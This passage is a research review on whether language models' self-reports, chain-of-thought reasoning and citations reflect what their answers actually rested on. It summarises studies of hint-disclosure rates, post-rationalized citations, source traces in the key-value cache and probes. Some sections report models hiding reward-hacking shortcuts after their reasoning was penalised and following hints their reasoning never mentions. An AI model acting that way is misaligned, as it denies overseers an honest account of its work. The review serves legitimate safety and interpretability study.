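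They also argue, independently of these results, that because a model does all its work with activations, a report that depends on activations needn't involve anything beyond ordinary processing. They reserve "introspection" for a separate process that monitors other processes, and say that behaviour alone can never establish it. But a detector that reliably distinguished reading from recall would be useful even if it did not monitor anything in this sense. The models' failure to tell a strange prompt from a strange internal state is a more serious problem, because the task is to identify a source.

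Lindsey does not appear to have published a direct reply, but he had already suggested that Claude might detect injections with a mechanism that responds to anomalies. He also wrote that the most prosaic explanation of his results was a set of narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect thoughts. So he disagrees with Singh and colleagues less about what Claude can do than about whether to call it introspection.

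In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten positions in a text had received an injection. The researchers found one small group of components that influences whether a model reports a change and another that helps to choose the position. Interfering with the first group could suppress the report even when the second still carried the location, so a model can hold the relevant information without reporting it.

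Reporting such a location may not take much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences. The fully trained OLMo 3 32B named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, and a simple probe found it 99.1% of the time. But a probe could also find the sentence more often than chance in untrained networks, so the disturbance leaves an easily detected trace. Rubin and colleagues warn that a model that succeeds on this task may still be unable to explain its reasoning or judge whether its answers are reliable.

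### Correct answers with nothing unusual about them

None of these experiments gave a model its own correct answers and asked which ones the evidence had justified, which it had recalled, and which it had guessed. Detecting anomalies would be of limited help in distinguishing these. An injected concept or a word inserted into the model's response stands out because it doesn't belong in the conversation. But when a model recalls that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells and the data agree, there is no anomaly to detect, unlike in Zhang and Li's reversed data.

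To test this directly, researchers would edit the evidence to find which of a model's correct answers depended on it. They would then return to the original conversations and ask both the model and other models that had read them what each answer had rested on. Including a nearly identical model among the observers would show how much of any advantage the first model had came from its stored knowledge, since the two would share it.

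## Whether stated reasons and citations show what an answer rested on

A model's answer usually comes with reasons or citations, so people rarely need to ask what it rested on. When a model writes "the patient denies any trouble sleeping, so there is no sleep disturbance", it gives an argument and implies that the denial led it to the answer. A citation implies the same about a document. Such a self-report is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. A stated reason can be true and relevant without being faithful. Nisbett and Wilson's students may well have been right that Tide was the best-known detergent, but that doesn't explain why the word pairs made them more likely to name it.

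### Planted hints

Researchers usually can't see what produced an answer, so they add an influence of their own and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose written reasoning mentions the hint.

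*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that models followed hints their reasoning never mentioned. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this kind of test to that paper. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tried six types of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

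Young gave the same types of hint to 12 newer and older reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 don't apply to reasoning models in general. The rate also varied by type of hint, averaging 35.5% for the least disclosed type. These rates depend on what counts as disclosure. When Young judged the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

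How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on which part of their output is checked. Many models write a long chain of thought and then a short final answer, which is often all that a user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both parts for keywords from the hint in 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. Both parts mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the chain of thought did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The final answer therefore didn't mention the hint in about two thirds of cases.

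The keyword counts don't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it in their answers. A keyword also appears when the reasoning mentions a hint only to dismiss it, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* points out that only 0.5% of answers mentioned a hint that the chain of thought had left out, far fewer than if the two parts were independent. But one would expect the same result if the final answer simply summarised the chain of thought.

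Most hints in these tests are misleading, but helpful hints are more relevant to what a correct answer rested on. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with both kinds. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The model may have been right to leave out some of the helpful hints, if it could have solved the puzzles without them. But a misleading hint, like Zhang and Li's reversed data, also gives the model a conflict to write about, unlike a helpful one.

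Even a good disclosure rate covers only influences that researchers can add and remove. They can do this with an expert's opinion in a prompt, but they can't easily do it with a base rate the model learned in training.

### Asking what could have mattered and what did

The reasons a model gives can depend more on how the request for them is worded than on what its answer rested on. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 30 numerical estimates and included a misleading figure with each question. For example, one prompt included the claim that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true number.

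When the prompt asked the models to list anything that could bias their estimate, they named the misleading figure in nearly every run. But for 52 of the 60 combinations of model and question, the figure had moved the typical estimate by less than 15%. When the prompt instead asked what had changed the estimate, they named the figure in only 5 to 9% of runs. Whether they wrote the list before or after the estimate made little difference.

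With the second wording, the models' reports did depend somewhat on whether the figure had affected their estimates. They named the figure as an influence in 10 of the 24 runs where the estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 15 of the other 336. That is a balanced accuracy of 0.69, slightly above that of the best of the eleven models that Zhou and colleagues tested with suggested answers. Still, the reports missed the influence in more than half of the affected estimates, and only 10 of the 25 reports of an influence were right by this measure.

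An outside reader might have done better, because in seven of the eight combinations where the misleading figure had a clear effect, the model's typical answer was that figure. Anyone who compared the two numbers would have noticed. The experiment gives a reason to ask what did change an answer, but no sign that the model has privileged access to how it reached that answer.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

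Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, which sometimes teaches it reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. According to Young, Chen and colleagues' models learned to exploit hints in this way but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training discouraged a model from disclosing its shortcuts. In a small run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that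 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

The 61% drop was in vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly may have fallen much less. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start (89 open, 11 silent) would have become 126 at the end (80 open, 46 silent). Open shortcuts would then have fallen by about a tenth, while silent ones roughly quadrupled.

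Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The same argument should apply to guesses. If a developer penalises a model for writing "I'm guessing", the model may learn to keep guessing without saying so.

### Citations that support a claim and citations the model used

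Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search and cites them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and one of the documents available to the model says it is Berlin. The model may take the answer from that document and cite it, or it may recall Berlin from training, look for a document that agrees, and cite that. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the same either way, and a reader who opens the document will find the claim confirmed.

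A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the document it cites, matters to a reader who checks a few citations in a long answer and trusts the rest because those were fine. If the model wrote the answer from memory, the checks show that its memory agreed with the documents in those places. They are weaker evidence about places where the documents contain information the model had not already learned.

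To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from each answer, usually a name or a title, into a document the model had not cited for it, and asked again. A model that cites the documents it used shouldn't cite another document just because the phrase was added to it. When the altered document was relevant to the question but previously uncited, Command R+ cited it for the same phrase in 57% of cases. Their statement that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness comes from this result.

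In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

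### What the missing control changed

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often a model would cite the same document without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan measured this rate as a control and subtracted it from the rate with the phrase. Both papers used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

| Where the phrase was planted | Command R+, cited with phrase (%) | Qwen, cited with phrase (%) | Qwen, cited without phrase (%) |
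|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage, not cited before | 57 | 14 | 0 |
| Unrelated passage | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Passage already cited for something else | 55 | 84 | 100 |

For a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the control had to be zero, because the prompt without the added phrase was the original prompt, and Khan and Bhuyan had set the model to give the same response to the same prompt. The 14% therefore needed no correction. The figure for unrelated passages hardly needed one either, since without the phrase the models cited such passages in only 0.2% of cases across all models and question sets.

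The control mattered for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The 84% in the table counts a citation anywhere in the answer, and the figure was 100% without the phrase, so it does not show widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence from which they had taken the phrase, the rates were 13% with the phrase and 0% without it. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the copied phrase, so their 55% may not have the same flaw.

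So the control doesn't explain the drop from 57% to 14%. One likely reason is that Command R+ could attach several citations to a phrase, whereas Qwen had to give exactly one per sentence. Command R+ could cite the altered document as well as the original, but Qwen had to replace one with the other. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63 to 70% of the time. Even if the altered document was never cited in the other cases, the overall rate would still be at least 36%, so this restriction explains only part of the difference. The models and the planted phrases also differed.

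Khan and Bhuyan summarise their results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The rates on the three sets of such questions were 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1%, or closer to one in eight overall. On a fourth set, based on web pages, the rate was 2.9%.

The test shows that a few matching words can move a citation even when the passage that supports the answer is still available. But none of these figures is the share of answers that came from memory. In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in the passage about him both times. A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either, because a model that answers from memory may pick the passage that fits best.

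Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable interpretation, that a model citing the altered passage could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered one now contains words from the claim. They did not check by hand how many cases this explains. It seems to fit the Batman cartoon poorly, because the added words break off before naming the role.

### Training for correct answers

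Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether a model that learns to answer correctly learns to cite faithfully. They compared Qwen with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen by reinforcement learning. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right.

The 12 comparisons covered three agents on four sets of questions. In 11 of them, the agent's rate did not differ significantly from Qwen's. The exception was R-Search on the web questions, with a rate of 5.9% compared with Qwen's 2.9%. These results are expected, because an agent received the full reward for a right answer even if it cited the wrong passage.

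The experiment could have missed a modest improvement, because it could reliably detect only changes of at least about seven percentage points, which is half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions. Khan and Bhuyan also made all four models answer from the same five passages to keep the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they choose what to read.

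### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for what triggers a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied activations from one run into the other to see which of them affected the model's tendency to add a citation.

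Early in the network, the most influential activations linked a name in the question to the same name in the document. Activations at the answer itself were not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, the citation could be right without depending on where the answer came from. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

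Their design may also exaggerate the role of names. The unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so the model could identify relevant documents by the word "Uganda" alone. A sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test of whether the model cites what it used.

### Recognising a right answer with a wrong reason

Even if models can't be relied on to give faithful reasons, they might notice when a reason fails to support an answer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model to answer a question correctly but explain it wrongly, without hinting at the error. In their sample response, 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or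 misleading.

The models scored 0.58 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means they answered yes about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Opus 4.5 0.33 and GPT-5 −0.05. When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong, the average was −0.08, no better than chance.

These scores measure whether a model agrees with itself, which is not quite the same as recognising bad reasoning. If GPT-5 ignored the instruction and wrote a sound explanation, it would lose the point for correctly calling it sound. The expected reply was also always "yes", so a model that tends to say yes would score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The scores for single models are imprecise, with a standard error of 0.21 for Opus.

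Even a model with a perfect score would catch only some unfaithful reasons. It could detect a faulty calculation like the one in Advani's example, but a post-rationalized reason may be an excellent argument. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that says so, the reasoning has no flaw to detect.

### What a faithful reason would leave open

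A stated reason can be faithful and still give the answer little support. A model might accurately report that it answered "no sleep disturbance" because most patients sleep normally. It would be useful for the reader to know that the interview had not settled the question, but the answer would be no better supported. The reason may also rest on a mistake that the model can't detect, such as another person's transcript being misfiled in the patient's file.

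An answer with a faithful citation may still not be evidence-grounded in Zhang and Li's sense. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document affected the statement, but they allow that if someone altered the document, the model might still give the same answer by using other evidence or its memory.

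## What a model's internal state records about the source of an answer

A model's activations may contain information about where an answer came from even if its written reasons leave it out. Van Dort and Heuss found activations that affect whether a model cites a document, but they did not trace how the model reached its answer. Other researchers have looked for a record of the source itself, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments that edit the key-value cache, a part of the model's working state.

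### The key-value cache

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier ones, and the closer the match, the more of the earlier token's value it takes in. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

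A token's key and value, which the model stores in a cache, depend on the text before the token. The cache entries for "Paris" are therefore different after a document about Paris than after a sentence about snow. Two conversations can contain the same question and answer, word for word, and have different cache entries for those words.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, used this to find out what a model's report of its source depends on. They gave four open models, two OLMo and two Qwen, a one-sentence document and a question about a well-known fact, such as what the capital of France is. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what they knew, and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

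| Document | Expected answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, then tested three explanations of how the model produces the report:

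1. It rereads the document and checks whether the answer is there.
2. It judges the answer against its own knowledge.
3. It uses information that has been in the cache since it answered.

If a model rereads the document to report its source, changing the document after the answer should change the report. The researchers deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence, and left the question and answer entries unchanged. No report changed in any of the four models. A model that had read and answered "Tokyo" still named the document as its source after the researchers replaced the document with a sentence about Ottawa, although it could quote the new sentence. A model that had answered "Paris" from memory still named its own knowledge as the source after they inserted a document that gave Paris as the capital.

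They then left the document alone and replaced the cache entries for the question and answer with those from another run. Both runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but only one had a relevant document. Every report changed to match the run that the entries came from, in all four models and in both directions. Entries from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97 to 100% of reports matched the run that the entries came from.

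The transplant didn't change the document, the visible words or the model's knowledge, so neither rereading nor a check against stored knowledge can fully explain the model's report. The report depends on what the model computed while answering. This meets Comșa and Shanahan's requirement that an internal state cause the report. It doesn't show privileged access, because anyone who reads an unedited conversation of this kind can work out the same source from the document and the answer.

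Stated confidence seems to work in a similar way. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a model computes information about its confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieves that information from the cache when it states a number.

### Changing the report by steering

A transplant copies much more than information about the source. To narrow this down, Afendulev and colleagues took the two smaller models and compared the cached values after relevant, true documents with those after irrelevant ones. They averaged the difference over many facts to get a direction *d* for each layer. They then edited the cached question and answer in runs about other types of fact:

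*V*′ = *V* ± *αd*

Here *V* is a cached value and *α* is the strength of the edit. Adding *d* makes the cache more like that of a run with a relevant document, and subtracting it does the opposite. When *α* is 1, the edit is as large as the average natural difference.

At a strength of 3, the edit changed 98.9% to 100% of reports, whichever kind of document the model had read. Random edits of the same size changed at most 1.1%. In the two main conditions, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document after the edit, so the edit had not just confused them. But at a strength of 1, the edit changed only 0% to 43% of reports, depending on the model and document. A strong edit may put a model into a state it would never reach on its own.

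Another test avoids this problem by exchanging only differences that occurred naturally. The researchers transplanted the cached keys and values for the whole question and answer, except for their component along the fitted directions. Only 1.1% of reports changed in OLMo and none in Qwen. When they transplanted only that component, 97.9% changed in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. Most of what determines the report in these runs therefore lies along the fitted directions.

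The same directions also influence the answer. In runs where the document gave a false answer such as Tokyo, the researchers shifted the model's internal values along these directions while it read the question and answered. Steering toward memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered fact, although the instructions were to use the document. Steering toward the document, when the instructions were to use memory, switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's answer. Random edits switched 24% of OLMo's answers to the document's answer, but at most about 4% in the other cases.

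### Whether the cache records that evidence was available or that the model used it

Afendulev and colleagues call the information in the cache a source trace. They leave open whether it records that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both. Their fitted directions can't distinguish these possibilities because they come from comparing runs with a relevant document to runs without one. The effect on answers can't distinguish them either, because a model that has registered no relevant document will answer from memory whether or not it keeps a record of what it used.

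Some results suggest that the trace partly reflects whether the model can find the evidence. When Qwen3-8B received the cached question from a run with an irrelevant document and was asked to read its own document, it answered in 77% of cases that the document did not mention the subject, although it did. But the report can also change while the model can still find the evidence. In 97% of runs where the cached question came from a run with a neutral sentence, such as the one about snow, the report switched to "own knowledge" and the model still read the false answer correctly from the document.

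In three of the four models, transplanting only the question changed at least 75% of reports, while transplanting only the answer changed at most 3%. The trace may therefore form before the model answers, when it could reflect only whether the document is relevant. But the question's entries could also record whether the model used the document, because the researchers counted everything between the document and the answer as part of the question, including the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

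In a follow-up, the researchers kept the false document and changed only the instructions, so that a model sometimes answered "Tokyo" from the document and sometimes "Paris" from memory. For 48% of OLMo's facts and 78% of Qwen's, both the answers and the source reports changed as intended, so those reports did not depend only on whether a relevant document was present. But the answers also differed, so anyone could tell from the answer which source the model had followed.

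The first row of the table, where the document and memory agree, matters most here. The researchers had checked that each model knew the fact, so it would have answered "Paris" without the document. Given the Tokyo document, it answered "Tokyo". By Zhang and Li's test, reversing the evidence changes the original answer, but removing it does not. The model reports the document as its source, and this experiment can't determine whether that report is accurate.

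The filtering leaves a similar gap, because the success rates of the edits apply only to runs that began with the expected report. Between 92 and 100% of runs qualified, except with irrelevant facts on the smaller OLMo model, which often refused to answer and where 81 to 82% qualified. Models therefore seldom named the wrong source in the clear cases. Nearly all the experiments also used one-sentence facts and the same wording for the source question. Given these limits, Afendulev and colleagues make no claim about how accurate source reports are in ordinary use.

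### When the document and memory agree

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) study answers that a model could have taken from either a document it was given or its training. They compare the model's activations with and without the document, reasoning that a document should affect the model differently if the training data already included its text.

One method runs the model on a prompt twice, once with a passage and once without it. At selected layers, it subtracts one set of activations from the other and measures how far the difference points in a particular direction. This gives one number per layer. A classifier then uses these numbers, along with some measures of the output, to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

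Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 250 Wikipedia passages each. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best standard methods that use only the text's probability. Leaving out the output measures made almost no difference, so the useful information was in the activations. The results held up fairly well when the two groups of passages covered similar topics.

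But even a perfect score would not identify the source of an answer. Yu and colleagues state that the method detects exposure to a passage in training, which makes recall possible, and that a model can still answer by reading a passage it has seen before. A passage it has never seen can also prompt it to recall something similar.

The method may not detect exposure reliably either. The passages counted as seen came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and those counted as unseen came from after February 2018. All nine models came out years later and may well have trained on both groups, in which case the classifier could be detecting the age of the text. On another collection, MIMIR, the classifier did no better than chance (0.48 to 0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute this to exposure in MIMIR being confounded with the source of the texts. That seems unlikely, because such a difference would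 normally make the two groups easier to separate.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on answers whose source was known. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing in each one without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. The probe learned to use the model's activations to distinguish recalled answers from those read in the passage.

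On new passages, the probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.66, so the wording carried some information about the source, but much less than the internal state did. On two other sets of questions, a probe identified the source 92 to 99% of the time. When the researchers paired a fact the model knew with an unrelated paragraph, the probe still classed 92% of the answers as recalled, so it was not just detecting that the prompt contained a document.

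For questions the model could answer from either memory or the document, the probe classed 87.1% of the answers as read from the document. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly rely on the document in such cases. This may be true, but the real source of these answers was unknown. In the probe's training data, the prompt contained the answer in every case labelled as read and in no case labelled as recalled. A probe that had learned to detect whether a relevant passage contained the answer would therefore give much the same result.

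The researchers tested whether the probe merely detects the answer's words by putting the right answer into an unrelated paragraph, where the model presumably had to rely on memory. The probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, about chance. The simpler probe had therefore learned more than whether the words appeared, though their presence still lowered its score. To check the 87.1% figure, someone would have to change the fact in each document and see whether the answers that changed were the ones the probe had classed as read from the document.

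### Removing an article from a forecaster's prompt

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed evidence and measured how this affected a model's confidence, not its choice of source. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. It typically receives a question and about five articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that it is right.

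Removing one article at a time gave 1,303 cases from 354 questions. In 460 cases, the average probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Across all cases, the correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.22.

These 107 cases aren't all proof of hidden influence. Each average came from only three runs, so some of the shifts may have been chance rather than an influence missing from the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues also measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, so a model could stop relying on an article and change one decisive sentence without reducing the overlap much.

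The model was much more likely to disclose its use of misleading articles that the researchers added. It adopted the false evidence and mentioned it for 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it for 2.5%. Like planted hints, misleading information creates a conflict that the model can write about.

Sarfati and colleagues then compared these shifts with a probe that estimates from the activations whether the model's answer is right. Changes in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, they did so 79% of the time.

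The difference between 0.57 and 0.22 is less informative than its size suggests. The 0.57 figure covers 1,792 cases, including the misleading articles, while the 0.22 figure covers only the removals. Misleading articles may have caused larger shifts, which are easier to track. The probe and the stated probability also both estimate the chance that the answer is right, so they should move together.

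The probe that Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector can't identify from a single run which article influenced a forecast. Someone has to run the model with and without the article, and the difference between the two stated probabilities already shows the effect.

The probe was more useful for calibration. In the table below, the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers used the two general-purpose GLM models without further training.

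| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe corrected the forecaster's overconfidence (the forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence) but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For the GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better, but the advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer clear after the researchers removed cases where the answer leaked into the reasoning.

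Probes on the forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They may have been detecting how hard the question was. *Masked by Consensus* distinguishes two kinds of information that a probe can use to predict correctness: features of the question that any model could pick up, such as its subject, and states of one particular model, such as whether it recalled a fact.

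### Answers that are fixed before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the written reasoning contributes by giving a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion weights, an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once. This forced answer matched the model's most common answer with reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of newer questions. The model's stated confidence with and without reasoning was also closely correlated, at 0.90 on the main set.

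Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. For many questions, then, the reasoning looks close to post-rationalization, an argument for an answer the model would have given anyway. But a matching answer doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part, because two different ways of using the same articles can lead to the same conclusion.

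The forced answers also gave some indication of when the model was guessing. Sarfati and colleagues looked at how the model spread its probability over possible answers before any reasoning. After reasoning, the model was right 56% of the time in the third of questions where one answer had dominated, and 13% of the time in the third with the widest spread. The prompt contained the right answer for 16% of questions in the first group and only 5% in the second. The researchers suggest that the spread could help to decide when to search for more articles, but they did not test this.

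Like stated confidence, the spread is a poor guide to whether a correct answer came from the articles or from memory. The smaller forecaster was right on 86 to 94% of questions when the answer appeared in the articles and on 26 to 33% when it didn't, so it could not have copied all of its correct answers from them.

### Whether a model can report what a probe can read

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion weights could detect changes to their own activations. In a variation on concept injection, he altered the activations while the models worked on ordinary test questions and asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials with and without a change. A probe on the same activations detected the change with 95.8%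 accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. The probe made no errors by the last layer before the model answered.

The models' outputs still carried some information about whether their activations had been altered. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident when its activations had been altered. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, including trials with a kind of change it had not seen in training.

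Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) has similar results but interprets them more cautiously. Its experiments injected a state associated with pain into models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The state changed what the models wrote, and a probe could easily read it, but without training, no model could identify it better than the text alone allowed. A small add-on learned to report it without error.

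This doesn't mean the models had an unused ability to report the state. A probe can find a pattern that the model never uses as information about itself, and training may create the connection needed to report it. Rubin and colleagues found a readable trace even in untrained networks, so such a trace alone doesn't show that a model uses it.

A signal can also be readable without much affecting the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims, such as that grass is purple, either as definite facts or as unverified rumours. Models followed the definite claims more often. Exchanging the part of the activations that encoded this difference, at eight layers, moved Qwen2.5-7B's choices by about a third of the effect of the wording. (The 68% that Shih and colleagues report is the sum of the effects in both directions.)

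They then applied a direction learned from facts about states to facts about countries, and vice versa. The direction separated definite claims from rumours almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but changing the activations along it had almost no effect on whether the model followed the claim. Part of the contrast may come from the method, because here they changed only one layer at a time.

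Afendulev and colleagues' transplants are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because changing the source trace changed the report. Their models also gave these reports without special training, possibly because relevant and irrelevant documents are common in ordinary training, whereas an injected disturbance is unlike anything in that training. A model may have learned to report whether a document was relevant but not whether its answer depended on that document.

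Fine-tuning might also teach a model to report the source of an answer, but it would need examples labeled with the correct source. The trained models in the injection experiments had such examples because the researchers knew which trials they had altered. When a document and a model's memory agree, someone has to edit the document and run the model again to label the source.

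## Correct predictions in AI-run research

AI agents increasingly choose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results themselves. When one of their predictions comes true, readers tend to credit the reasoning behind it. How much credit that reasoning deserves depends on how many predictions the agent made and how often such predictions come true even without good reasoning.

### How lucky predictions accumulate

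Suppose an agent makes 1,050 predictions. It has good evidence for 50 of them, and 80% of those come true. The other 1,000 are guesses, and 5% of those come true. The agent then has 90 correct predictions, of which 40 rested on good evidence and 50 were lucky guesses. If it reports only those 90, every prediction in the report is correct, but more than half are lucky guesses.

If each of the 90 successful hypotheses is then tested on a second prediction, independent of the first and with the same chance of coming true, an average of 32 informed hypotheses and 2.5 lucky ones pass again. Luck then accounts for 7% of the successes. Each correct prediction makes the odds that a hypothesis is informed 16 times higher (0.80/0.05). Those odds start at 1 to 20, rise to 4 to 5 after one success, and reach about 13 to 1 after two.

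The second test has to be a new prediction, because repeating the same experiment can expose chance measurement errors but not a lucky guess. Suppose an agent guesses, for no good reason, which of twenty additives gives the highest yield in a chemical reaction, and it is right. Another laboratory will get the same result, which confirms the claim about the additive but doesn't reveal that the agent was guessing. The agent's reasons still matter to anyone who wants to know whether its explanation is correct or whether to try its next suggestion.

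Further tests help much less when the predictions are easy to get right. If the agent predicts only whether something will go up or down, half of the uninformed predictions come true, and 93% of the successes are lucky. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so a hypothesis needs seven successes in a row, instead of two, before it is more likely to be informed than not.

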